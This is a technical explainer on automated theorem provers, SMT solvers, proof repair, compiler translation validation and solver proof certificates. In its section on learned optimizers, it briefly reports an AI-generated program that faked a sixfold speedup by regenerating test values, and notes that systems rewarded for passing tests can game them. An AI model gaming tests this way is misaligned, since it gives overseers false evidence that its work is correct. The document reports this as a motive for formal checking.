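Z3 and some other solvers can also choose instances by building an interpretation. They find values that satisfy the formulas without quantifiers, then look for an i at which the quantified formula fails under those values. If one exists, they add that instance and search again. If none exists, the values are a genuine counterexample.

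### Quantifiers in superposition provers

Superposition provers don't need triggers. Suppose the owner of a file can always read it, and the goal is that every file has at least one reader. The negated goal is that some file, c, has no reader. The prover works with two clauses, in which x and u can stand for anything of the right type:

- canRead(owner(x), x)
- ¬canRead(u, c)

The prover then looks for values that make the two canRead formulas identical, a step called unification. With x = c and u = owner(c), the clauses contradict each other, which proves the goal. E-matching with canRead(owner(x), x) as the trigger would find nothing, because it needs a canRead formula without variables and the problem contains none.

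The prover takes one clause at a time, usually a short or old one, and combines it with the clauses it has already processed. It deletes redundant clauses as it goes. For example, if it has the clause that Ann can read every file, it no longer needs the clause that Ann can read the log. The order in which it takes the clauses can determine whether it finds a proof in a second or not at all, so Vampire's competition mode tries many strategies for a short time each.

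### Which prover suits which problem

SMT-COMP, an annual competition for SMT solvers, has used the SMT-LIB collection of problems since 2005, according to *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* (2026), and it gives solvers 20 minutes per formula. Solvers tend to solve far fewer formulas when they contain quantifiers. Yices2 solved all 3,821 formulas in a division without quantifiers, in less than half a second each on average, according to SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025). For formulas with quantifiers over unknown functions and data types, SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists cvc5 as the best solver, with 1,714 of 4,426 solved.

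The best solver also changes with the kind of formula. Solvers in the 2025 competition scored a point for each formula they solved:

| Category | What the formulas contain | Formulas | Best score | Another solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF_UFLIA | linear integer arithmetic and functions, no quantifiers | 300 | SMTInterpol 286 | Yices2 283 |
| LIA | linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers | 300 | Z3-alpha 232 | cvc5 223 |
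| BV | machine integers with quantifiers | 1,040 | cvc5 952 | Bitwuzla 839 |
| AUFBV | machine integers, arrays and functions with quantifiers | 761 | Bitwuzla 528 | cvc5 214 |
| Equality_NonLinearArith | quantifiers and products of variables | 10,232 | cvc5 6,722 | iProver 3,992 |
| ANIA | arrays, quantifiers and products of integers | 78 | SMTInterpol 9 | cvc5 5 |

The limiter's condition would belong near the first row. In the rows for machine integers, cvc5 beat Bitwuzla on formulas without arrays but solved fewer than half as many as Bitwuzla on those with arrays, so it helps to have several solvers available, as Why3 does. Solvers that run on many processor cores can do better still. In the 64-core track of the 2026 competition, Bitwuzllob, a parallel version of Bitwuzla, came first on machine integers without quantifiers, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the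 research group that co-developed Bitwuzllob.

Superposition provers compete in CASC, which counts the problems each system solves with an acceptable solution (CASC, *The CADE ATP System Competition*). In 2025 Vampire won all eight divisions and solved more problems than all its competitors combined, according to TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025). TU Wien helps develop Vampire. In July 2026, Vampire competed against 22 other systems and again won every theorem-proving category, its developers report in FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026).

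Vampire is therefore a good first choice for a problem with many quantifiers and little arithmetic. But a first-order prover isn't always the best choice for quantified problems. In SMT-COMP's division for quantified formulas without arithmetic, the SMT solver cvc5 scored 1,714 and the first-order prover iProver scored 1,058.

Mesnard, Marianne and Payet (2026) ran a more practical test on Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. In *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification*, they ran the provers Vampire and E on properties already proved in an interactive tool, including termination and the correctness of sorting programs. First-order logic has no built-in induction, so they generated an induction axiom for each property that needed one and fitted their scheme. They also let the provers use properties from earlier in the library.

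With one minute per property, the paper reports an average success rate of about 83%. This is the average of the rates for 11 libraries, two of which are small and difficult. The two provers together succeeded on about 91% of all 463 properties in the paper's table. At that time limit, E proved no properties that Vampire didn't also prove.

The provers proved only 45% of the properties of a program for the greatest common divisor, because the program has two procedures that call each other and the researchers' induction axioms don't cover that case. They also failed to prove two of three properties of the Ackermann function, whose proofs need one induction inside another. A proof assistant handles both kinds of proof.

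### The three possible answers

| Answer | SMT solver's output | Superposition prover's output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | unsat | Theorem | the verification condition is valid |
| Counterexample | sat | CounterSatisfiable | some interpretation makes the condition false |
| No answer | unknown, or a timeout | GaveUp or Timeout | the condition may be valid or not |

The outputs of SMT solvers confuse many newcomers, because "unsat" is the good news. It means that the solver has refuted the negated goal.

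A counterexample shows that the verification condition is false, but the program may still be correct. The engineer should first run the program on the reported inputs. The 8-bit limiter does return −56 for v = d = 100, so it has a bug.

Now suppose the engineer gives Run's loop the invariant v ≤ 100 and forgets v ≥ 0. The verifier rejects the call to Limit and might report ds = [5], i = 0 and v = −1. These values satisfy the invariant but violate Limit's precondition. No execution reaches them, because Run starts with v = 0 and never lowers it below 0. The program is correct, and the fix is to add v ≥ 0 to the invariant. When a counterexample gives a variable a value mid-loop that the program can't produce, the invariant is usually too weak. If the impossible value comes from a procedure call, the problem is probably in the called procedure's contract.

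An engineer can also look for such states before running a prover. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a checker that runs the program on random inputs, records the states it reaches, and alters them slightly. If an altered state satisfies the invariant, the checker runs the loop body once and tests whether the required property still holds. For Run with the weak invariant, it might change v from 40 to −10 and apply an increase of 5. The new speed is −5, which violates the postcondition that v is at least 0. Other tests remove one part of the invariant at a time to check whether the proof depends on it.

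Some reported counterexamples do not even falsify the verification condition. When a solver returns "unknown" on a formula with quantifiers, it may still supply the values it had at that point. These values satisfy the instances of the quantified formulas the solver tried, but may violate others.

A timeout is the least informative result. According to Wesselink and colleagues, the statement may be false, the invariant may be too weak, a necessary fact may be missing, or the solver may have been given too much material. Raising the time limit often helps little. In the Prolog experiments, the two provers together proved about 84% of the properties within one second, and only seven percentage points more within 60 seconds.

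### When a harmless edit breaks a proof

A proof that worked yesterday may time out after an engineer renames a variable or adds an unrelated lemma. The condition still means the same thing, but the solver may try cases in a different order or choose different instances of the quantified formulas. Verification engineers call this proof instability. It makes verified software harder to maintain, but it doesn't invalidate a completed proof.

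Mariposa, a tool from 2023, measured the problem in several large verified projects. It shuffled the order of the formulas, renamed symbols and changed the solver's random seed, then counted how often each proof still succeeded. Most proofs were stable, but a small share succeeded after some changes and failed after others. If 1% of 5,000 conditions are unstable, 50 proofs could fail after an unrelated edit.

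Even simplifying a formula can slow a solver down. In *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, Abbasi and Darulova (2026) simplified formulas with 51 rewrite rules for floating-point numbers, such as replacing u + NaN by NaN, the special value for an undefined result. They applied at most two rules to each formula and ran each of four solvers five times on the original and simplified versions. In the worst cases, the simplified version took 33.4 times as long in Z3, 5.6 times in MathSAT, 4.5 times in cvc5 and 1.8 times in Bitwuzla.

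One formula in the experiment came from a proof that resizing a rectangle never gives an undefined or infinite result. Simplifying two multiplications by zero in it made Z3 22% faster and cvc5 7% faster, but made MathSAT 28% slower and Bitwuzla 40% slower. The experiment covers only floating-point arithmetic, and the largest slowdowns are not typical. But the results show that a person can't reliably judge by reading a simplified formula whether a solver will solve it faster than the original.

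A proof can also fail because of how the verifier groups its conditions. Dafny normally sends several assertions to Z3 in one query, and Wesselink and colleagues found that an assertion that verifies alone may fail in such a group. They therefore measured effort in Z3's resource units, which count the solver's steps and don't depend on the computer's speed. A proof that uses nearly all of its resource limit is likely to break first, so engineers can use these measurements to find fragile proofs before an edit breaks them.

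### Repairing a proof that fails or times out

It is worth testing whether the statement is true before attempting any repair. Wesselink and colleagues used language models to write Dafny proofs for 37 algorithms, most of them from graph theory. Seven statements remained unproved after they had tried every way to help the solver. They then ran their checker on these statements and found that all seven were false as written.

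If the statement seems to be true, the easiest repair is to **add assertions**. An assertion in the middle of a procedure splits a long argument into two shorter ones and shows which half fails. It can also supply a term for a trigger to match. In the example about files, asserting that the owner of c can read c provides the instance that E-matching was missing.

The next step is to **restrict triggers**, so that the solver generates fewer useless instances. There are two common ways to state that a list is sorted:

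```
forall i :: 0 <= i < |ds| - 1 ==> ds[i] <= ds[i+1]
forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |ds| ==> ds[i] <= ds[j]
```

If the trigger for the first line is ds[i], the term ds[0] produces ds[1], which produces ds[2], and so on forever. The second line can use the pair ds[i] and ds[j] as its trigger, which creates no new terms, and it proves ds[0] ≤ ds[9] in one step instead of nine. But 100 list terms give 10,000 pairs to consider.

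If the solver still has too much to process, the engineer can **hide definitions**. In Dafny, an opaque predicate is one whose definition the solver can't use until the programmer reveals it. Wesselink and colleagues hid the predicates in a procedure's contract, in its loop invariants and in the contracts of the procedures it calls. They revealed each definition only in the small lemmas that needed it. For the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyzes the possible paths through a program, hiding only some definitions left 36 timeouts and used 2,098 million resource units. Hiding all of them removed the timeouts and reduced resource use to 144 million units. In all 11 documented uses, the full method led to a verified procedure after other repairs had failed. The researchers caution that their analysis is incomplete, and there was no comparison group, but this is the strongest evidence for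 any of the repairs.

Another option is to **split the procedure**, moving parts of the code into smaller procedures or parts of the proof into lemmas. The solver then proves a time-consuming fact once, with little else to process, and the rest of the proof can use it. The 37 verifications contain 2,351 lemmas, about 64 per algorithm.

Dafny can also split the proof without changing the code, by checking each assertion in a separate query. This cut the effort for one graph procedure from 113.2 million to 5.2 million resource units. But splitting can also make verification harder, because the solver may have to repeat shared work for each assertion. For another algorithm, the solver ran out of memory with split queries until the researchers also hid some of the definitions.

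The repair that takes the most work is to **restructure the code**. Different programs for the same task can produce quite different verification conditions. A loop over an array needs bounds checks and invariants about ranges of indices, while a recursive function on a list needs recursive definitions and lemmas about them. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, tested how much this matters by having a language model write four Why3 programs for each of 73 programming tasks, using either arrays or lists and either loops or recursion. Of the 292 programs, 96 verified at first, and 154 did so after two rounds in which the model could change the invariants, lemmas and other proof hints but not the program's behavior.

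At least one version verified for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the most successful of the four styles. Trying all four therefore gained five tasks, while the two rounds of proof repairs gained 58 programs. Tasks and programs are different units, but the figures support trying to repair the proof first and rewriting the program only if that fails. The array and list versions have separate contracts, which Yu and Martins did not prove equivalent, so an engineer who replaces one version with another should check that the new contract still requires everything the old one did.

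## Proving that two programs behave the same

When an engineer rewrites a working program, for example to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification of the new one. This requires no contract, and the comparison covers everything the old program computes, including what a contract might have left out. The body r := 0, which satisfied the limiter's first contract, fails this comparison because the original limiter returns 90 for inputs 60 and 30. But the old program's faults also count as correct, so a program equivalent to the wrapping 8-bit limiter must return −56 for v = d = 100.

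Compilers routinely rewrite programs. LLVM, a compiler framework for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, has about 2.6 million lines of code. In *Alive2* (2021), Lopes, Lee and colleagues considered it impractical to prove all of that code correct, so they used translation validation, which checks each output of the compiler against its input.

### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result for every input. Compilers need a weaker relation, called refinement, because languages such as C leave the result of some operations undefined. A new program refines the old one if the old program allows every behavior of the new one.

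Lopes and Regehr give a small example in *Alive2 Part 1*. The old function returns x / y, and the new one returns 8888 if y is 0 and x / y otherwise. Division by zero is undefined behavior in LLVM, so any behavior is acceptable in that case, including returning 8888, and the new function refines the old one. The reverse replacement is wrong, because a caller that relied on 8888 could now get anything.

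C also leaves signed overflow undefined, while most processors wrap around. A C compiler may therefore replace the test x + 1 > x with "true". On a processor that wraps, the original test would be false when x is the largest integer, but C defines no result for that case. A tool that required equivalence would reject this optimization and many like it.

LLVM optimizes programs in its own intermediate language, which has two main kinds of undefined behavior. After immediate undefined behavior, such as a division by zero, anything may happen. The milder kind is a value called poison. An addition with the flag "nsw" (no signed wrap) returns poison if it overflows, and later arithmetic that uses poison also returns poison. Poison causes immediate undefined behavior only when it is used where an actual value is required, for example to choose a branch. The compiler can therefore move an addition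 to a place where it might overflow, as long as nothing there depends on the result.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by three cases, which must hold for every input:

- If the old function triggers immediate undefined behavior, the new one may do anything.
- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return any value or poison, but it must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
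- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

Lopes and colleagues found a bug in LLVM that violated the third case. An optimization regrouped a sum of four 8-bit numbers, ((a + b) + c) + d, as (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could perform two additions at once, but it kept the nsw flag on every addition. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the old version computes 0, then 100, and returns 0. The new version starts with 100 + 100, which overflows, and returns poison. Dropping the flag fixed the bug.

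### A worked example at 8 bits

Suppose a compiler wants to replace (x × 2) / 2 by x, where x is a signed 8-bit integer. The two results can differ if this formula is true:

∃x. (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x

In SMT-LIB, with "bv" marking the operations on machine integers, it becomes:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 8))
(assert (not (= (bvsdiv (bvmul x #x02) #x02) x)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat" and can give a counterexample such as x = 64. So if multiplication wraps, the replacement is wrong, as the cancel rule was in an e-graph.

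Now suppose the multiplication has the nsw flag. The product is poison unless x lies between −64 and 63, so the results have to agree only for those values. One more line adds this condition (#xc0 is −64 and #x3f is 63):

```
(assert (and (bvsle #xc0 x) (bvsle x #x3f)))
```

The answer changes to "unsat". The first two cases of the definition don't rule out the replacement, since returning x can't trigger undefined behavior. The replacement is therefore a refinement. The reverse replacement, from x to (x × 2) / 2 with the flag, is not a refinement, because for x = 64 the old program returns 64 and the new one returns poison.

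For the same reason, if overflow is undefined and v and d are non-negative, a compiler may replace the limiter's test v + d > 100 with d > 100 − v, but not the reverse.

The solver's answer covers only 8-bit integers, and a rule can hold at one width and fail at another. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, which covers adding rules that simplify instructions, therefore recommends checking width-dependent rules at an unusual width, such as 13 bits, and at 1 bit.

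### Alive and Alive2

*Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (2015) introduced a language for writing peephole optimizations, which are rewrites of a few neighboring instructions. The Alive tool either proves an optimization correct or returns a counterexample. Its developers translated more than 300 LLVM optimizations into the language and found that eight were wrong.

Its successor, Alive2, reads LLVM's own intermediate language, so it can check what the compiler did to an actual program. It splits the refinement question into several queries for Z3, such as whether the new function can trigger undefined behavior when the old one doesn't.

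Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, in which about 36,000 functions test optimizations of the intermediate language. Alive2 flagged 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from its own faults or from tests designed to fail. The researchers reported 47 bugs, and 28 of them had fixes by publication. LLVM normally passed these tests, but they were coarse. A test of replacing division with a shift, for instance, might only check that the output contains a shift instruction.

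Some violations exposed disagreements about the language itself. LLVM's specification was vague about how "select", its conditional expression, treats poison. It allowed at least five readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones.

Results on ordinary programs were more modest. The researchers compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 changes to functions. Alive2 proved 5,364 of them correct, found 84 violations, and ran out of time or memory on 5,934. Another 12,840, over half the total, involved features it did not support. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

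Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, so a "correct" result applies only to runs that stay within that number of passes. If an optimization merges 32 passes into one, the old loop needs 64 copies to cover just two passes of the new one. In a test on 36 randomly chosen known bugs, Alive2 missed seven. One appeared only after about 65,000 passes, and one involved an infinite loop. It missed the other five because of a simplification in how it models memory.

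Alive2 is designed to avoid false alarms, so it does not report a bug if the counterexample depends on a feature that the tool only approximates. If Alive2 times out, the optimization may or may not be correct. Despite these limits, the LLVM project now asks contributors to include at least one Alive2 proof when they propose a new simplification.

### Proofs for every width and any number of passes

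A single proof in a proof assistant can cover all widths and any number of passes, but somebody has to write it. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which generates the outline of a Lean proof and handles the routine cases of undefined behavior. A language model fills the gaps and, in parallel, proposes counterexamples. Lean's kernel checks whichever result comes first.

Trivet settled 147 of 148 transformations based on LLVM's public repository, half of them valid and half invalid. Alive2 could attempt 30 of the valid ones, which had fixed widths and no loops, and proved 20 with a limit of two hours each. Trivet proved all 30. Half of these 30 were chosen because they are hard for SMT solvers, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical optimizations. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the 15 easy ones, while Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes, so it makes sense to try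 Alive2 first.

One hard case that looks simple is proving that (x / y) × y ≤ x for unsigned integers when y is not 0. The inequality always holds because rounding down can only make the product smaller. At 32 bits, Alive2 had produced no result after two hours, because the solver breaks multiplication and division into operations on single bits and loses their algebraic structure. Trivet proved the 32-bit case in under six minutes.

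Another example replaces a loop. The old function divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new function computes n / (a × b) directly. Write x for what is left, q for the number of subtractions so far, and ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down. The invariant is

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋.

At the start, q is 0 and x is ⌊n / a⌋, so the invariant holds. Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1. The loop ends when x is smaller than b, so ⌊x / b⌋ is then 0, and the new function returns q. The old function assumes that a × b is not 0 and does not overflow, so the new division is safe too.

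Trivet so far handles only integer operations and simple loops that no longer appear in the new function. When it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, as happened for one invalid transformation, it cannot determine whether the two functions behave the same.

### Comparing programs with an e-graph

*HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses e-graphs, which store equivalent expressions together. The tool puts both programs into one e-graph and applies rewrite rules. If the programs end up in the same equivalence class, it reports that they are equivalent. It works on MLIR, a family of intermediate languages that preserves loops in a form close to the source code.

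HEC has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and Boolean operations. Fixed rules don't work well for loops, because the right-hand side of the rule depends on the program. Suppose a loop handles 101 array elements one at a time. A compiler may unroll it into a loop of 50 passes that handle two elements each, followed by one pass for the last element. Unrolling by 4 would produce a different body and different bounds. HEC therefore searches for pairs of loops that fit a known pattern, uses Z3 to check that the bounds agree, and generates a rule for that pair. After applying the rule, HEC searches again, because merging two loops can reveal another match.

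The researchers tested HEC on 12 numerical programs, such as matrix multiplication and a neural network layer, and changed their loops in various ways. Most checks took less than a minute. Unrolling one loop inside another made checking harder because the code grows quickly, and the slowest example in the main results took 380 seconds. For arithmetic rewrites, the largest test had 108,012 lines of code and took about 38 minutes.

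HEC also exposed two kinds of error in mlir-opt, MLIR's standard optimization tool:

- **Loop bounds:** A loop runs from n + 10 up to 2n. For n = 5 that means from 15 up to 10, so the body should never run. In the unrolled version it runs once.
- **Loop fusion:** One loop copies each array element into the next position, and a second loop then adds 1 to every element except the first. An array of four elements that starts with 5 becomes 5, 6, 6, 6. After mlir-opt merges the loops, each pass copies an element that the previous pass has already increased, and the result is 5, 6, 7, 8.

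HEC declares two programs "not equivalent" when it runs out of rules to apply. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict is too strong, because an e-graph can fail to connect two equivalent programs. The errors in mlir-opt are still convincing because anyone can check them by hand on the values above. Z3 checks whether two loops meet a pattern's conditions, but a positive verdict also depends on the patterns themselves being right, which the researchers assume.

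### Optimizations from learned systems

A conventional optimizer can only apply the rules its developers gave it, but a language model can propose an entirely new algorithm, and someone must then show that it does the same thing as the old one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai et al., 2026) lists many learned optimizers whose developers relied on tests for this. These optimizers include AlphaDev, which found faster sorting routines by reinforcement learning; AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms; and several generators of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips.

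Tests can prove that two short sorting routines behave the same, though they can't do this for most programs. A routine that only compares and moves its inputs behaves the same way on any two inputs with the same order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so 13 tests cover every input to a routine that sorts three numbers.

Tests can accept many incorrect GPU kernels. An audit that Ye and colleagues cite found correctness failures in 39.5% of the kernels that one optimization system had accepted. In another project, an apparent sixfold speedup came from a program that regenerated the test values instead of storing them. A learned system rewarded for passing tests may find ways to pass them without preserving the program's behavior.

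Some projects use formal checks, including LLM-Vectorizer, in which a language model rewrites loops so that the processor handles several elements at once. Alive2 accepted the results for 38.2% of the test programs. Many of the others may still be correct, since Alive2 often runs out of time. T-LLM combines a tool that checks loops up to a fixed number of iterations with a language model as judge, and its developers reported a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model and uses Alive2 to check every output. If the check fails, the model tries again with the feedback. The model's optimizations did not outperform those of Wyvern, an existing optimizer.

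Ye and colleagues gave AI agents 189 functions written in Lean and asked for faster versions, each with a proof that it returns the same result as the original on every valid input. The agents succeeded for 156. One original function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both taking and skipping each element, which can mean checking 2ⁿ combinations for n elements. The new version fills in a table in about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times as fast. Its proof relates each table lookup to the old function's result for the rest of the list. Such large speedups were rare, and the median across all 189 functions was about 12%.

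The same method works for code that is fast only on certain inputs. If the new function g agrees with the old function f whenever a condition P holds, then a program that tests P and calls g if P is true and f otherwise equals f on every input.

In a test of this approach on real software, agents translated existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean, then optimized 17 of them. The agents produced 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 typical uses. The average speedup across all 51 was about 12%. But the Lean versions were tested, not proved, to match the original programs, and even after optimization they ran at about a seventh of the originals' speed. The experiment shows that agents can prove such rewrites, but it doesn't yet show that this is a practical way to speed up a C program.

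### Translating from C to Rust

Many organizations want to move old C code to Rust, which prevents most memory errors. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that checks such translations. No existing formal definitions describe C and Rust in the same terms, so R2C2 compiles both programs into LLVM's intermediate language and compares the results.

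The programs may still store their data differently. A C array is a pointer to its first element, while Rust's Vec is a record with a pointer, a length and a capacity. R2C2 relates both to the same abstract list. The proof shows that if the two programs start with the same list, they finish with matching results. AI agents write the part of the proof that is specific to each program, and Rocq checks it.

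Kim and colleagues had a language model translate 519 C programs. R2C2 proved, for any number of loop passes, that 486 of the translations refine the originals. It also found three wrong translations that two earlier tools, one based on bounded checks and the other on symbolic tests, missed. The remaining 30 may be right or wrong. On average, R2C2 took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation, which is cheap for a proof that covers every execution. But the programs were small benchmarks with one public function each.

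### Deriving the specification from the source

The statement to prove can also come directly from the source code. In February 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presented a translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. The process had four steps:

1. A program called rocq-dove reads a Rocq statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
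2. A language model writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing tool converts the translation back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same logic.
4. A model proves the theorem, and a checker confirms that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions.

Defining a correct translation was the difficult part. Two data types correspond if functions in both directions undo each other. This condition is too weak for logical statements, because any two true statements satisfy it. If a C++ compiler is correct, for example, a translator could turn "my C++ compiler is correct" into "true". The generated theorem therefore requires the parts of a statement to correspond as well as the whole.

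Models translated and proved 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. The other 39 were six especially difficult statements and 33 that depended on them. People solved the six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then completed the other 33. Models never succeeded when they attempted a statement together with more than nine others it depended on, so the system gave them the translations it had already verified.

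Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.5 years for the proofs, which would make the project over 350 times as fast. The comparison is unreliable, partly because the 15 hours cover only the six difficult statements and exclude the work of building the system. Theorem Labs also based the 2.5 years on earlier projects, which verified a median of 2,558 lines of code per person per year. That rate roughly fits the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements, but Theorem Labs applies it to the 215,000 lines of proof, which would take 84 years.

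## Checking the prover and what it relies on

Every proof so far has depended on tools and assumptions that could be wrong. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running system. For the limiter it has seven parts, and if any of them contains an error, the vehicle can be faulty even though the engineer has finished the proof.

| Part | Example of an error | What happens to the limiter |
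|---|---|---|
| Specification | the contract limits the speed but doesn't require any movement | r := 0 passes, and the vehicle never moves |
| Model of the language or processor | the verifier treats + as mathematical addition, but the processor wraps around | the limiter returns −56 for v = d = 100 |
| Translator | the verifier omits the condition for the "else" branch | r := v + d + 50 passes in that branch |
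| Prover | the solver reports "unsat" for a satisfiable formula | the engineer never sees the counterexample |
| Compiler | it turns the repaired test d > 100 − v back into v + d > 100 | the overflow returns in the machine code |
| Runtime | it overwrites an entry in the list of increases | Run passes a negative increase to Limit |
| Hardware | one bit of the result flips | 90 becomes 122 |

Errors in the translator do occur in practice. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) lists three known bugs in a version of Verus from October 2026, each of which lets Verus prove a false postcondition for an ordinary program. One arises because a tactic for evaluating expressions treats two different shifts as equal. In these cases the solver's answer is correct, but Verus has sent it the wrong formula.

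### How often solvers are wrong

Solvers are large programs. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counted 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, excluding comments and tests. Researchers look for bugs in solvers by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a language model read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate formulas. They inserted the generated formulas into older ones that had once triggered bugs, then compared the answers of different solvers. If one solver answered "sat" and another "unsat", they evaluated the formula with the first solver's values to determine which solver was right. About ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports. Developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and had fixed 40 by publication.

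| Type of bug | Z3 | cvc5 | Consequence for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 | no answer |
| Invalid model ("sat" is right, but the values are wrong) | 4 | 2 | a misleading counterexample |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 1 | possibly a false proof |

Only a wrong "unsat" produces a false proof, and unlike a counterexample it gives the engineer nothing to inspect.

*ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) reports that a separate 14-day campaign on cvc5 found five new bugs, three of which an attacker could exploit. Exploitable bugs matter most to a service that runs the solver on formulas from strangers.

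In November 2026, Philipp found that solvers were still giving wrong answers. Z3 in its default configuration reports "unsat" (no solution) for a formula requiring a set B to contain 0, lie within {0, 1, 2, 3} and satisfy |B ∪ B| = 4, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all these conditions. He also found that older versions of Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for machine integers, mishandle a "let" that sets several variables at once, because they can use one variable's new value in the definition of another. For example, when a program swaps lo = 90 and hi = 60 to put them in order, this bug could set both to 60.

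These counts don't measure how often a solver gives a wrong answer in ordinary verification, because fuzzers look for unusual formulas and most of the Once4All bugs affected only development versions. None of Philipp's examples can arise from the queries he checked, because Verus doesn't generate such formulas. But long use doesn't rule out bugs, since three of the Z3 bugs that Sun and colleagues found had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

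### A certificate for the limiter

A proof certificate removes the solver from the trusted base. The solver logs every inference, and a much simpler program checks the log. The earlier search for a violation of the limiter's first postcondition started from five clauses, and the certificate needs four of them:

| Step | Clause | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¬armed ∨ ¬(v + d > 100) ∨ r = 100 | program |
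| C | v + d > 100 ∨ r = v + d | program |
| D | armed | negated postcondition |
| E | r > 100 | negated postcondition |
| F | ¬(r = 100) ∨ ¬(r > 100) | arithmetic, multipliers 1 and 1 |
| G | ¬(v + d > 100) | D, A, E, F |
| H | v + d > 100 ∨ ¬(r = v + d) ∨ ¬(r > 100) | arithmetic, multipliers 1, 1 and 1 |
| I | the empty clause | G, C, E, H |

The checker confirms that A, C, D and E come from the original query, then tests each new clause by assuming its opposite:

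1. For F, it assumes r = 100 and r > 100. The log gives a multiplier for each, and adding r ≤ 100 to 100 < r gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.
2. For G, it assumes v + d > 100 and reads the listed clauses in order. D makes armed true, A then forces r = 100, and E makes r > 100 true. That contradicts F.
3. For H, it assumes v + d ≤ 100, r = v + d and r > 100. Adding them again gives 0 < 0.
4. For I, it has nothing to assume. G makes v + d > 100 false, C then forces r = v + d, and E makes r > 100 true. That contradicts H.

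The empty clause is an "or" with no parts, so it is false, and deriving it shows that the original clauses contradict each other. The checker can be small because it doesn't have to guess or search.

The checker has more work to do when the solver logs less. Philipp extended Z3 to record the multipliers and the order of the clauses. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Fleury and Schurr, 2019) replayed proofs from the solver veriT, which recorded arithmetic clauses without multipliers, so Isabelle had to find the right combination. veriT also made some changes without logging them, such as removing double negations, and the replay had to allow for these between any two steps.

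The log needs entries for rewrites too. *crush* (2026), which describes a proof tool for Lean, gives as an example a cvc5 rule that simplifies a machine integer complemented twice to the integer itself. The log names the rule, and the tool matches it with a lemma already proved in Lean. If a solver used the false rule (x × 2) / 2 → x on 8-bit integers, nobody could prove the matching lemma, and the replay would fail.

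### Replaying proofs in Lean

*LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sends a Lean goal to cvc5 and turns the resulting certificate into a Lean proof. The tool supported about 200 of the more than 662 rules in cvc5's proof format. For each of 163 rules, the researchers proved a matching Lean theorem. Another 37 were too general for a single convenient theorem, so a small program picks suitable lemmas for each use. The last five involve computation, such as showing that two polynomials are equal, and use programs verified in Lean.

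Mohamed and colleagues compared the tool with Ethos, a checker written in C++, on problems in the kinds of logic that their tool supports:

| Checker | Proofs from cvc5 | Accepted | Accepted without gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 (71%) | 14,099 (65%) |
| Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 (98%) | 18,018 (84%) |

The last column matters because cvc5 sometimes leaves a hole in a certificate, which is a step it asserts without justification. Both tools check all the other steps, but a certificate with a hole is not a complete proof. For most problems, Lean-SMT took at most ten times as long as Ethos to check the certificate.

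Lean-SMT takes longer but leaves users with less to trust. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, so a mistake in Lean-SMT's replay code can make a proof fail but can't make an invalid one pass. Ethos users have to trust both the C++ program and the file that defines cvc5's proof rules for it, where one wrong rule could let an invalid proof pass.

The kernel also guards against differences between the two logics. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one value, but a Lean type can be empty. The statement "some x of this type equals itself" is therefore always true for the solver but false in Lean if the type is empty. If a proof step depends on this assumption, the replay fails unless Lean can establish that the type has a value.

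*Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) notes that this kind of replay does not yet support machine integers, so it would not work for the 8-bit limiter. The paper instead uses bv_decide, a Lean procedure that breaks the problem into bits. According to Philipp, part of that check relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

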